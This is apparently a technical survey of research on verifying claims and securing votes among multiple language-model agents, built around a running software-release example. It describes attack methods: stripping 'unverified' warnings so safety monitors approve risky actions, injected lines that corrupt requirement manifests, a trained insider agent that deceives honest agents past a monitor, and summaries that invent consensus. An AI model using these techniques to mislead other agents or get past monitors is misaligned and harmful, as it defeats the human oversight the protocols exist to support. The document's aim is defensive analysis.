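Ghosh's benchmark has 926 messages from real tool runs, including the 712 false ones that the models of deployed protocols mostly accepted. PCM rejected 626 of these, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. In five of the ten, the sender cited a test pass from before a code change that made the tests fail. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file it had since overwritten. R can reduce this risk by refusing old evidence, and can compare a file's hash with the bytes it actually holds.

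All 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own report stayed unproven, as intended. But PCM missed two of Ghosh's targets, which were no false acceptances and proof of at least 99% of honest claims. It proved 76 of the 78 honest claims. The two it failed to prove were claims to have reached a website that returned a "not found" error.

The low acceptance rate partly reflects tuning. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages. Thirteen of those exploited faults that Ghosh fixed before enlarging the benchmark and repeating the test. Ghosh also chose the types of lie, so an attacker who tried other types might succeed more often.

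For comparison, Ghosh modeled SCITT, a standard for recording signed statements in transparency logs. The model checked whether the cited records were in a log but not whether they supported the claim, and it accepted 550 of the 712 lies. Most of PCM's advantage therefore comes from its rules for matching records to claims.

Attaching evidence adds little overhead compared with running a model. A message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times its size without proof, and takes around a millisecond to check. The sender may have to wait about a second for a checkpoint that includes its latest records. Protecting the signer is a greater burden, because anyone who steals its key can forge messages, grants and log records.

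### How an unverified claim comes to look verified

The result "unproven" helps only while it stays attached to the claim. Suppose C reads "D says the tests passed (unverified)" and tells A "the tests passed". C has added no new claim, but A now reads D's claim without the warning. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how losing such warnings affects safety monitors, which are models that decide whether an agent may take an action.

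Hu wrote 40 requests that would be acceptable only with proper authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a company dashboard. The monitors saw each request with four different notes. One read "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized", and another read only "this action is authorized". The table shows how often five of the eleven monitors approved the requests.

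| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Claim with no marking | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

All five models approved an unmarked claim almost as often as a verified one. The first four were much more cautious when the claim carried a warning. Qwen2.5-3B still treated the claim as permission, and several other small models also mostly ignored the warning.

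Removing the warning also removed the name of the agent making the claim, so the table doesn't separate the two effects. In another test, Hu described the claim only as "requester-reported", and Qwen2.5-14B still approved 87% of the time, compared with 16% when the note said "UNVERIFIED". For that model, at least, saying that a claim came from the requester didn't work as well as saying that nobody had checked it, so a verified sender label would probably not be enough either.

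Models often drop the warning without any attack. It disappeared completely from 10% to 13% of the 60 summaries Hu examined, and from 36% to 90% of the short notes that different models wrote for an agent's memory. Whether the warning survives evidently depends on the kind of rewriting as well as the model. Llama-3.1-8B kept the warning's meaning in all 12 of its summaries but lost it in 90% of its memory notes.

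Hu then passed marked claims through a summariser and a memory step before a monitor read them. Approval of the risky requests rose from 0–5% to 57–81%, depending on the monitor. However, with the warning intact, the monitors had also refused 47–100% of 16 harmless requests, and after the two rewriting steps they refused none. The warning made them more likely to refuse any request, so preserving it would not be enough for them to judge requests well.

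A better summariser kept the warning's wording 98% of the time, but the two monitors tested still approved 43% and 48% of risky requests. The summariser tended to state the authorisation as fact and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end. Instructing monitors to reject unverified authorisation worked for some models, but it made one more vulnerable and made another refuse many legitimate requests.

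Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as structured data, but did not build such a system. PCM does something similar by letting each receiver work out the status again from the evidence. If C forwards D's original message, A's runtime will still find the test claim unproven, whatever C writes about it.

### Requirements lost between authenticated agents

Instructions can change as agents pass them on, too. Suppose the company tells an orchestrating agent to release version 7.3 to at most 5% of customers on the first day. The orchestrator tells the next agent to "start with a small release", and that agent chooses 20%. Every message may be authentic, but the second agent never received the company's limit.

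*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to prevent this. In its system, an orchestrator reads the request and briefs two workers, and a merger turns the workers' proposals into a decision. The paper compares ordinary structured data with a "requirement manifest". For each requirement, the manifest holds an exact quotation from the request and a condition that code can evaluate, such as release_percentage ≤ 5. Code discards any item whose quotation isn't in the request, signs the manifest, checks it on arrival, and tests the final decision against every condition. If the decision fails, the merger can correct it once. If it fails again, the system does nothing.

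The table shows how often Qwen3-8B carried out a decision that violated a requirement. Each figure covers 48 artificial tasks.

| Method | No attack | Requirement altered in transit | False tool result given to a worker | False priorities given to the merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data, no check | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Structured data, model as checker | 18.8% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
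| Unsigned manifest, code as checker | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed manifest, code as checker | 14.6% | 0% | 14.6% | 12.5% |

Signing made a difference only when someone altered the requirement in transit. The code then enforced the attacker's version if the manifest was unsigned, but detected the change and stopped if it was signed. For signing, the experiments used a message authentication code with one shared key, but every result was the same when the researchers later replayed the checks with real signatures.

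The safer methods mostly avoided harm by refusing to act. Without an attack, the signed manifest and the unchecked structured data each produced a correct decision in 43.8% of tasks, but the signed version refused to act in another 39.6%. R could accept that many refusals if a person were available to handle them.

Chen and colleagues also had a model check the same decisions as the code, without letting it affect the outcome. Of 61 decisions that violated a requirement, the code flagged 78.7% and the model 59.0%. The code also raised fewer false alarms. It missed violations when the manifest omitted or misstated a requirement, and no unsafe decisions remained when the manifest was built from the correct requirements. The comparison provides little evidence about stronger models, because the two others tested fully, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, made only 4 and 11 bad decisions that could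 be used for it.

Those two models also made more unsafe decisions with signed manifests than with structured data when nobody attacked. The rate rose from 2.8% to 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and from 8.3% to 16.7% for gemma-4-12b, because the code enforced requirements that the orchestrator had copied incorrectly. The researchers did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

An attacker can exploit this step. The researchers added one line to the orchestrator's input that withdrew a requirement, rewrote it or told the orchestrator to omit it. With signed manifests, unsafe decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In every unsafe case, the attack had corrupted the manifest before the code signed it. Checking the quotations didn't help because the attacker's line was now part of the request.

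The researchers then designed extra checks to run before signing, such as searching the request for words like "must" that no manifest item covered. When applied to the recorded runs, these checks blocked every unsafe decision that the added line had caused, but they also refused 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of requests without an attack, for the three models in the same order. The blocking result overstates the protection because the researchers knew the attack's wording when they wrote some of the word lists.

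The company can put a few important limits, such as "at most 5% on the first day", directly into the gate's configuration so that no model has to extract them. For less routine requests, a person could compare the manifest with the original before anyone signs it. Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of confirmation for irreversible actions but did not test it.

### Blocking a summary that claims consensus

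The company may also want a readable account of the review. If A and B approve because the tests passed, but C objects that the tests never covered refunds, a model asked for a joint conclusion may write that the reviewers "agree on a cautious release", which none of them proposed.

Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, built the Active Provenance Gate to stop such summaries. One model writes a summary of a debate, and a stronger model checks whether the debate's records support each sentence. The summary's fidelity is

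PF = supported sentences / all sentences

Software publishes the summary only if PF is at least 0.95. Otherwise, it returns the unsupported sentences to the first model for correction. After three failed attempts, it publishes a report of the unresolved claims and conflicting sources instead.

A threshold of 0.95 requires support for every sentence in a summary of fewer than 20 sentences. A 40-sentence summary can pass with two unsupported sentences, and one of those might be "all reviewers agreed". A claim of agreement matters more than most sentences, so R should check it separately against the votes.

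The researchers tested the gate on simulated crisis committees that had to divide a fixed budget. Before correction, average fidelity was 0.288 in debates with severe conflict and 0.183 in those with mild conflict. Correction raised it to 0.617 and 0.586. The gate still blocked 75% of summaries under severe conflict and 60% under mild conflict, so a user who wanted a joint recommendation usually didn't get one.

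Masłowski and Chudziak say that ordinary summarisers work well under mild conflict, but they report lower initial fidelity there. Their prompt also encouraged invented agreement, because it asked for a consensus and gave the model no option to report that there wasn't one. That option would be easy to add, but they didn't test how many false summaries it would prevent.

The result also depends heavily on which model does the checking. When the cheaper model checked its own summaries, it accepted 85.6% of those the researchers considered unsafe. The stronger model gave the same summaries an average fidelity of 0.300. But the researchers acknowledge that no human annotators scored the summaries, so a mistake by the stronger model would also distort the measurement.

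In a survey, 33 people compared the gate's output with ordinary summaries. For a debate that ended in deadlock, 75.8% judged the gate's report more faithful to the evidence. Their average trust in it was 3.27 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for the ordinary summary, which invented a compromise. For a less divided debate, they trusted both about equally. Most participants were students or graduates, so emergency managers under time pressure might react differently.

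The gate checks a summary only against the debate record. If D wrote "the tests passed" during the review, a summary that repeats the claim has a source and can score 1.0. The gate could avoid this by treating D's statement as evidence only of what D said, and requiring the executor's record before the summary can say that the tests passed.

### When the observer is wrong

The executor can make a false report too. An attacker might take it over, or an operator might connect it to the wrong copy of the code. The signer would still log the false result correctly, and the inclusion proof would still be valid. Ghosh assumes that executors report honestly, but notes that an executor that recorded a successful web request under the name of a command-line tool could make PCM treat the request as proof that the tests passed.

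Moving trust from D to an executor is still useful, because a simple program that runs a fixed command is easier to check than a language model and can't be persuaded to report a pass. But the tests run the code under review, and a malicious update might try to alter the result. The part of the executor that reports the result should therefore run where the tested code can't reach it.

More observers can help if different people operate them. Suppose three executors run the same tests and at most one reports falsely. R can then rely on any two results that match, but only if the tests give the same result each time. If all three executors download the code from D's server, they may honestly test the wrong file.

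The party that performs an action can also provide evidence. Ghosh describes a scheme called Notarized Agents, in which the service an agent calls signs a receipt for the action. A payment company's receipt would be better evidence that the refund had been paid than the service agent's word. But the payment company can't say whether the customer deserved the refund, and it might have its own reasons to misreport.

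Some facts come from a source that takes no part in the vote. B might say that a public database lists no known vulnerabilities in version 7.3's libraries. The Web Proofs that Grigor and colleagues used for model calls could show that the database returned that answer. R would then depend on the database being correct and up to date, but not on B quoting it honestly.

CCTI, a research centre funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, wants to extend this idea to confidential business records. In its example, a manufacturer's agent is looking for a supplier, and one supplier's agent says the supplier has a small carbon footprint. CCTI plans attestations that tie data to its source, and proofs that combine these attestations without revealing the records. The supplier could then prove that its metered emissions were below a limit without disclosing its production figures. CCTI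 presents the benefit as a hypothesis and has not yet published results.

CCTI is meant to do this without trusted intermediaries, but the buyer would still have to trust the meter. If the supplier had installed it on only one of two chimneys, the signature and the proof would be valid but the total would be wrong, and the buyer would need someone to visit the factory to find out.

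## Limiting a malicious agent that holds a valid key

If D is malicious and has a valid key, it still has only one of the four votes, and R needs three matching votes. But D can write to A, B and C while they are discussing the update. If it persuades two of them to approve a harmful release, its signature completes a valid quorum certificate. Blocking a good release is easier, because D needs only one other reviewer to reject it.

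The classical bound, n ≥ 3f + 1, doesn't cover this kind of influence, because a reviewer that D has misled still follows the protocol and signs what it believes, and so counts as honest. Two studies by overlapping teams at Tulane University measured how much damage an insider like D can do. Both excluded the insider's own vote from the result, so they measured only its effect on the other agents.

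### An insider in a game of numbers

*Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents start at random positions on a line from 0 to 20 and try to meet at one position within ten rounds. In each round, every agent sends a short message and declares its next position. Three honest agents ran on GPT-4o, with prompts that made each one stubborn, suggestible or neutral. A malicious insider could read their messages and positions and choose its own, but it couldn't alter their prompts, memories or outputs. It won if the honest agents failed to meet.

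With a fourth honest agent in the insider's place, the agents met in 95% of games. An insider that was only prompted to prevent agreement reduced this to 86%. Another insider, trained against a simple model of how the honest agents moved, reduced it to 83%, even though it chose only a position, which software put into a fixed sentence.

Each figure covers 500 games, so the drop from 95% is real, but the gap between the two insiders could be due to chance. With two stubborn agents and one neutral one, the honest agents met more often with the trained insider present (96%) than without it (82%), although each mix of temperaments had only 50 games. Sun and colleagues call their results preliminary and tested no defences.

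### An insider trained to persuade

The later study, *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. It repeated the game with honest agents built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, and added a debate. Three honest agents and an insider discussed multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, for three rounds. The insider argued for a wrong option the researchers had assigned, and the honest agents then gave their final answers.

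The insider's model was less than half the size of the honest agents' models. It had their instructions and records of past debates, but no access to their internals. It trained mostly against an imitation of the honest agents, so that it could learn which arguments worked without much practice on the real ones.

The insider reduced the share of honest agents' final answers that were correct from 68.9% to 25.4%. Under the strongest earlier attack that the researchers reproduced, the share was 42.8%. In the number game, the insider reduced agreement from 45.8% to 14.0%.

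A monitor built on the same model as the honest agents read each finished debate and tried to name the insider. It succeeded in 13.0% of debates, and it also named an insider in 20.5% of debates that had none. In 68.5% of debates, at least two of the three honest agents chose the insider's option and the monitor failed to identify the insider. On R's committee, those two votes and D's would make a quorum, so D would obtain a valid certificate for the wrong answer at least that often.

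One question asked for the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4. All three honest agents had answered 10. The insider wrote that the numbers add up to 12 and announced a "final consensus" on that answer. One honest agent then switched to 12, citing the insider's calculation.

The researchers had told one of the three honest agents to be extremely suggestible, which made the attack easier. But if the insider had misled only that agent, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%, so it must have misled the neutral agents too. The honest agents also had to reply in one to three sentences, which left them little room to check a calculation. In the number game, the insider was the strongest attacker against four of six other models and was ineffective against one, Gemma-3-12B. It was also ineffective in networks where only one agent could read its messages, so R's operators can reduce D's influence by limiting which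 agents can read its messages.

### Giving confident agents more weight

Limiting the audience also limits what honest reviewers can learn from one another. Several researchers have instead tried to keep the discussion open and give less influence to agents that are probably wrong.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, use confidence to decide who is probably wrong. Their protocol, CP-WBFT, measures each agent's confidence in its answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident than itself. The protocol then gives each remaining answer a score

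score(r) = (1/|S_r|) ∑_{i ∈ S_r} C_i

where S_r is the set of agents that answered r and C_i is agent i's confidence. The highest score wins, and the number of supporters only breaks ties. For example, if two agents answer "1" with confidences of 0.40 and 0.60, and a third answers "2" with 0.80, then "2" wins because 0.80 is more than the average of 0.50.

Under CP-WBFT's scoring rule, a supporter who is less confident than the others lowers the answer's average, whereas in ordinary weighted voting an extra supporter always helps. One very confident agent can also defeat any number of less confident ones.

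Zheng and colleagues measured confidence either by asking the model to state a number or by training a classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer was right. They tested seven agents, six of which (85.7%) they called Byzantine. With the classifier, CP-WBFT selected the right answer every time, on mathematics questions and on questions about whether a request was safe to answer. With stated confidence, it was right on 90% to 100% of the mathematics questions, depending on the network, but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions.

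### Why the 85.7% result does not break the classical bound

Zheng and colleagues present this as tolerance far beyond the classical limit of one third. But their six Byzantine agents were weaker models that tried to answer the question, not attackers. In one setup, these agents ran GPT-3.5-turbo and the one honest agent ran GPT-4o-mini. The Byzantine agents were not instructed to lie about their confidence.

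The researchers used ten questions from each dataset, chosen because strong models usually got them right and weak models often didn't. Even so, when all the agents could read one another's answers and stated their confidence, 70% of their first answers to the mathematics questions were correct. If the one honest agent was always right, the six "Byzantine" agents were right about 65% of the time. In the tests with the classifier, exactly one answer in seven was correct at the start. The classifier then had to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones, as the researchers had trained it to do.

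The classical bound applies to guaranteed agreement among honest agents, whatever the faulty ones do. Zheng and colleagues measured how often the selected answer was correct when the faulty agents behaved in one particular way. Their protocol also used confidence signals that gave information about which answers were correct.

Six real attackers could remove that information by running the honest agent's software, submitting a different answer and reporting the same confidence. Nobody comparing the reports could then tell which side was honest. The classifier wouldn't solve this, because it needs every agent's activations, and D's operator decides what to supply as D's.

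### Scoring by the receiver

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, object that CP-WBFT relies on attackers to report their confidence honestly. They retested it with malicious agents that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. They also proposed an alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which each agent judges the answers it receives:

1. Each agent answers the question and asks its own model to score the answer from 0 to 1 for correctness.
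2. It exchanges answers with its neighbours and scores theirs in the same way.
3. Among the neighbours whose answers score lower than its own, it discards up to F with the lowest scores.
4. It shows its model the remaining answers and their scores, and asks for a revised answer.

The agents repeat the last three steps for a fixed number of rounds. With seven agents and six rounds, this takes 91 model calls.

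F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that a reliable agent is assumed to have. Unreliable neighbours include honest agents that are wrong. Suppose F is 1 and agent A scores its own answer 0.8, B's 0.9, C's 0.7 and D's 0.3. A discards D's answer. But if D argues well enough to score 0.75, A discards C's answer and keeps D's.

Discarding messages can also split a network. Suppose six agents form two groups of three, and each agent has only one neighbour in the other group. If every agent discards that neighbour's answer, the groups lose contact and may settle on different answers. SAC therefore needs a network that is (F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The two groups of three fail this test for r = 2. Four reviewers who all read one another pass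 it, so they can use SAC with F = 1.

On such a network, discarding messages can't split the agents into isolated groups. Every answer that a reliable agent keeps also has a score at least as high as the lowest score that agent gave to any reliable agent's answer. This guarantee covers only scores, so A can still keep D's false argument if it earns a high score.

The table shows how often most of the honest agents ended with the right answer in a fully connected network of seven agents. In the first three tests, four agents used the stronger model listed, two used a weaker model and one was malicious. In the last test, four used the stronger model and three were malicious.

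| Questions | Stronger model | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (100 problems from MATH) | GPT-4o-mini | 49.0% | 78.0% |
| Common sense (30 questions) | GPT-5 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Mathematics competition (AIME 2025) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0% | 76.7% |
| Mathematics competition (HMMT-25) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0% | 93.3% |

False confidence clearly ruins CP-WBFT when agents report their own confidence. The benefit of SAC is less clear. On HMMT-25, four of the seven agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and all four were right every time before they read anyone else's answer. An immediate majority vote would therefore have scored 100%, but the exchange reduced this to 93.3%. SAC helped in other tests. On a larger set of mathematics problems with small open-weight models, the stronger agents improved from 68% to 72% and the weaker ones from 42% to 55%.

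The malicious agents were also crude. They sent a weak model's answers with false confidence scores and didn't adapt their arguments to persuade anyone. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this behaviour, and warn that an overconfident agent may give its neighbours' correct answers low scores and never recover from its own mistake.

### Content filters against the trained insider

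Ju and colleagues tested both methods against their more persuasive insider. They also tested a filter like Anand and Pappas's, which removes the highest and lowest numbers. The answers in the debate are letters, so each agent instead ignored the one dissenting neighbour whose answer had the least support.

They changed CP-WBFT so that an agent couldn't simply claim to be certain. Their software calculated confidence from the probabilities that the agent's model gave to the tokens of its answer:

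C = exp((1/k) ∑_{l=1}^{k} log p_l)

where p_l is the probability of the l-th of k tokens. Each agent then ignored neighbours with less confidence than itself. The researchers left out CP-WBFT's final scoring step because it always returns one answer. In the number game, every round would then have counted as agreement.

This measure is harder to fake, but it depends on token probabilities, which the researchers had because they ran every agent themselves. In R's committee, D's operator runs D and could report false probabilities. The researchers rejected the activation classifier because a defender can't look inside the attacker's model. The same objection applies to token probabilities unless someone independent supplies them.

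| Defence | Debate accuracy, without → with insider | Agreement in the number game, without → with insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% → 25.4% | 45.8% → 14.0% |
| Removing outlying answers | 68.4% → 46.1% | not tested → 23.3% |
| CP-WBFT, with measured confidence | 67.9% → 32.3% | 71.5% → 13.8% |
| SAC | 68.3% → 36.8% | 25.1% → 13.7% |
| Training the honest agents on attacks | 71.3% → 68.8% | not tested |

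In the debate, all three filters improved accuracy, but it remained more than 20 points below its level without an insider. In the number game, CP-WBFT helped honest agents agree when there was no insider but made no difference when there was one. SAC made agreement less likely even without an insider.

Removing outlying answers worked best of the three filters, probably because the insider was often the only one giving its answer at first. But this filter can also remove an honest reviewer's answer. If only C has noticed that version 7.3 deletes customers' files, the filter hides C's objection from A and B.

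Training the honest agents worked far better. The researchers collected debates with an earlier version of the insider and trained the agents to prefer the answers they had given when no insider was present. Accuracy stayed at 68.1% even against the strongest earlier attack, which the training hadn't included. But they didn't retrain the insider against the improved agents, and the twelve in-band defences cited by Narisetty and colleagues also looked strong until other researchers designed attacks against them.

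### Weights based on past performance

R could also give more voting power to reviewers with good records. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network*, propose this for a group of models that answer users' questions and record the results on a blockchain. Each model j has a weight

w_j = α · Q_j / ∑Q + β · T_j / ∑T, with α + β = 1

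where Q_j is the quality of its answers and T_j is its trustworthiness. The weights add up to 1.

The model that receives a question acts as leader and sends its answer to the others. Each writes its own answer and votes for the leader's unless it considers its own better. If the votes in favour have more than two thirds of the total weight, the leader combines those votes into a threshold signature. A second round, with the same two-thirds requirement, confirms the result.

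The leader also sets the weights, based on how the other agents performed in the previous round. If the others accept its weights, a malicious leader could give itself more than two thirds of the total and approve its own answer.

Luo and colleagues keep the classical limit of one third, but in their proof they apply it to the number of faulty models when they should apply it to those models' combined weight. Suppose D has earned a weight of 0.4 and six honest agents have 0.1 each. D can sign an approval with three of them and a rejection with the other three. Each side then has a weight of 0.7 and passes the two-thirds test, although only one agent in seven is malicious. With equal votes, a committee of seven could tolerate two malicious agents. Weighted voting is safe from contradictory results only if malicious agents hold less than a third of the total weight. D can earn weight by judging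 a hundred easy updates correctly before it attacks.

In the experiments, 15 volunteers rated ten models to set the quality scores, but the researchers assumed the trust values instead of measuring them. They report that their protocol improves "consensus security", including by 1.2% in a case where the other protocols already exceeded 98%. But they define security as the probability that enough weight supports the leader's answer, so a group that approved everything, including a malicious answer, would score perfectly.

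The same volunteers rated the final answers, and their satisfaction was 8.8% higher than with a group of models that had no consensus protocol. In another test, four models proposed ways to avoid 20 road accidents. The proposals selected by weighted voting scored an average of 92.25 out of 100, compared with 86 to 88 for the individual models. This suggests models can help choose good answers. But all four started with equal trust, and the researchers don't describe any of them as malicious, so the test provides no evidence about an insider like D.

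### Keeping content filters out of the vote count

A content filter can catch errors in messages with valid signatures. If D signs a message saying that 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 12, A's model may notice the mistake and ignore the message. But the filter has to read what D writes, so D can choose words that will earn a high score, whereas no wording will make a forged vote verify under B's key. If D's operator knows which model does the scoring, it can try thousands of versions in private and send the one that scores highest.

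R's operators can use both, provided the filter affects only what reviewers read and not which votes R counts. If a filter could remove a reviewer from the count and lower the quorum to match, D could win by making C look unreliable. Weighting votes by a model's rating of each answer creates the same risk. With one vote per reviewer and a fixed quorum, a filter error can't give D a second vote, though it can still mislead A or B.

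R can also limit D's influence by having each reviewer examine the update alone and cast a hidden vote before any discussion. If three of these votes match, R can act on them before D has a chance to argue with anyone. Otherwise, R can open the discussion and require a person's approval when a reviewer changes its vote to "approve" because of a claim by D that no independent record supports.

This protects A and B from D's arguments, but it also keeps them from hearing C's. If C alone finds the fault that deletes customers' files, the other three votes are enough to publish the release before C can explain. R could let any reviewer pause a release by submitting a test that fails when the executor runs it. D could still cause delays with misleading tests, but the executor would have to be able to reproduce each failure, and a person could then examine the test.

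## When honest, authenticated agents are wrong together

Now suppose none of the four reviewers is malicious, nobody has stolen a key or planted an injection, and each reviewer casts a hidden vote before any discussion. Version 7.3 contains a script that deletes the files of customers who hold accounts in two currencies. All four reviewers run the same model, which fails to detect what the script does, so R receives four valid approvals and publishes the update.

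In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) analyse cases where enough agents to form a certificate follow the protocol exactly but still certify a wrong action. In their example, the agents approve giving a software account write access to a production system that it should only read. "Honest" means only that an agent signs its own votes, answers in time and never signs two conflicting votes. He and Yu call an honest agent's mistaken judgement an epistemic fault.

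### Why classical theory leaves this out

Engineers designed many consensus protocols to keep copies of a database identical. Each copy receives the same commands in the same order and runs the same program on them. If someone tries to withdraw $50 from an account that holds $30, every correct copy rejects the withdrawal. Some protocols also check whether a command is valid before anyone votes on it. This check is also ordinary code that gives the same result on every correct machine, and a machine that gets a different result is faulty by definition.

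When language models do the checking, an agent can follow every rule of the protocol and still misjudge the command. R's operators could count such an agent as Byzantine, and the classical guarantees would then hold as long as malicious and mistaken reviewers together numbered no more than f. Someone has to justify the value of f, though. A company may have good reason to believe that an attacker can take over only one of four separately run machines, but it has no similar reason to believe that only one of four copies of a model will overlook the same script.

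He and Yu prove that counting votes can't solve this by itself. Two reviews can have identical votes, signatures and hashes, with nothing in the reviewers' evidence to distinguish them, even though the update is safe in one and harmful in the other. R's checking code receives the same input both times, so it must make the same decision. To rule out the harmful case, R needs something else, such as a program that tests directly for the harm, independent evidence, or a justified limit on how many honest agents will make the same mistake.

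### Two budgets for honest mistakes

He and Yu develop the last of these options. They add two numbers to the classical f:

- e is the number of honest agents that may approve the same harmful proposal.
- u is the number of honest agents whose approval of a good proposal may be missing. They may reject it wrongly, abstain, run out of time or send an answer that the code can't count.

Neither number is a hard limit. Let F be the number of honest agents that approve a particular harmful proposal. For a chosen risk δ, the budget e is the smallest number for which

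Pr[F > e] ≤ δ

The definition of u is similar, with its own risk ε. If δ is 5%, more than e honest agents may approve the harmful proposal 5% of the time.

The budgets are separate because failures can do two kinds of damage. If A, B and C all overlook the deleted files, their votes together form a false certificate. If A wrongly rejects a good update and B's model runs out of time, no false certificate forms, but the good update may not reach a quorum.

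### Choosing a threshold

For n agents and a quorum of q votes, He and Yu derive three conditions:

q > f + e

2q > n + f

q ≤ n − f − u

A harmful proposal can collect at most f votes from malicious agents and e from mistaken ones, so the quorum q must be larger than f + e. The overlap rule, 2q > n + f, prevents contradictory certificates. It doesn't include e because a mistaken agent still signs only one vote per round. A good proposal must still be able to reach the quorum if all f malicious agents withhold their votes and u honest approvals are missing. If e and u are both zero, the conditions reduce to the classical ones.

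The table applies them to ten agents, with f = 2 and u = 1.

| Honest agents that may be wrong together (e) | Lowest q that stops a harmful proposal | Lowest q that prevents contradictory certificates | Highest q that a good proposal can reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | q = 7 works |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | q = 7 works |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | No threshold works |

With e = 5, two malicious and five mistaken agents could supply the seven votes needed to pass a harmful proposal. Raising the quorum to eight would stop them, but a good proposal might then fail with only seven votes. A company that would rather delay a good update than publish a harmful one could still choose eight and refer failed votes to a person.

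Counting mistaken agents as Byzantine would be safe, but it would require n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1, so with f = 2 and e = 3 the company would need 16 agents instead of ten. Ten are enough because mistaken agents, unlike malicious ones, don't equivocate.

R's committee has n = 4, f = 1 and q = 3. It can tolerate only one mistaken approval in addition to D's vote. If D withholds its vote, A, B and C must all approve, so the committee cannot tolerate a missing approval from any of them. To tolerate one malicious reviewer, two mistaken approvals and one missing approval, R would need six reviewers and a quorum of four.

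This calculation assumes that e stays at two when the committee grows. If the new reviewers are copies of the model that A, B and C already use, e may grow too. Suppose that model overlooks a kind of harm in 2% of harmful updates, and every copy overlooks it in the same updates. If there are enough copies to form a quorum, at least 2% of harmful updates will then get a certificate, no matter how many more copies vote.

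### Estimating the budgets

To estimate e and u, He and Yu would test a committee on proposals whose correct answers are known, then use cautious upper estimates to choose q. They recommend repeating the test at least every 30 days, and whenever a model, its tools or its information sources change.

They illustrate the calculation with invented results for two committees of seven, with f = 1. The committee of identical agents has e = 5 and u = 2, so no quorum works, because q would have to be more than six and at most four. The mixed committee has e = 2 and u = 1, which allows a quorum of five. Because the results are invented, the example is not evidence that mixed committees make fewer shared mistakes.

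He and Yu's definition for a whole class of proposals requires that the chance of any harmful proposal in the class exceeding the budget be at most δ. The example also estimates something weaker, which is how often a single proposal exceeds it. With δ at 5%, one harmful proposal in twenty could receive more mistaken approvals than the budget allows, and an attacker would try to submit that one. He and Yu acknowledge that average results don't protect against someone who chooses the cases.

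Measuring rare failures requires very large tests. If a committee reviews 300 harmful updates without exceeding its budget, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. R's operators can measure common mistakes this way, but they can't use a few hundred old updates to show that a failure rate is as low as one in a million.

### How often separate judges make the same mistake

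Long before language models, software engineers tried to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently by running 27 of them, written at two universities from the same specification, on a million test cases. The individual versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case substantially more often than independence would predict. Some cases are difficult for everyone, so versions failed together even though the programmers hadn't copied one another.

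Models from different companies may have more in common than those programmers did, because developers can train them on the same texts and refine them with similar methods. The elmerdata blog post *9 Judges, 2 Votes* describes a study by Guneet Kohli of Apple that tested nine leading models from seven families as judges. Together, the models' judgments carried about as much information as two independent votes.

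A common formula for the number of effective votes is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. By this formula, nine judges are worth two if ρ is about 0.44. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3. Other studies that He and Yu cite are consistent with such a ceiling. Turkmen and colleagues found that shared errors limit what majority voting can gain, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that polling models about facts can amplify misconceptions they share.

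*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which concerns software development by people and agents, gives a formula for the chance that every reviewer misses a fault. If each of K reviewers misses it with probability p,

P_miss = p^K + ρ(p − p^K)

The formula treats the reviewers as if they made one shared judgement with probability ρ and independent judgements otherwise. Suppose each reviewer misses a fault 20% of the time. Three independent reviewers would all miss it 0.8% of the time, and five would do so 0.03% of the time. If ρ is 0.25, the figures are 5.6% and 5.0%, so the last two reviewers hardly help. The paper's simulation agrees with the formula, as expected, because it uses the same assumptions. The paper leaves open whether models from different companies behave this way.

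Even an accurate measurement of ρ isn't enough to determine e. Suppose A and B each err half the time, independently of each other. If C errs whenever exactly one of them does, and at no other time, all three are never wrong together. If C instead errs exactly when both or neither of them do, all three are wrong 25% of the time. In both cases each reviewer errs half the time, and any two reviewers' errors are uncorrelated. R's operators therefore need to record how many reviewers approve each harmful test update, as well as how often each pair errs together.

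### Different reviewers, same evidence

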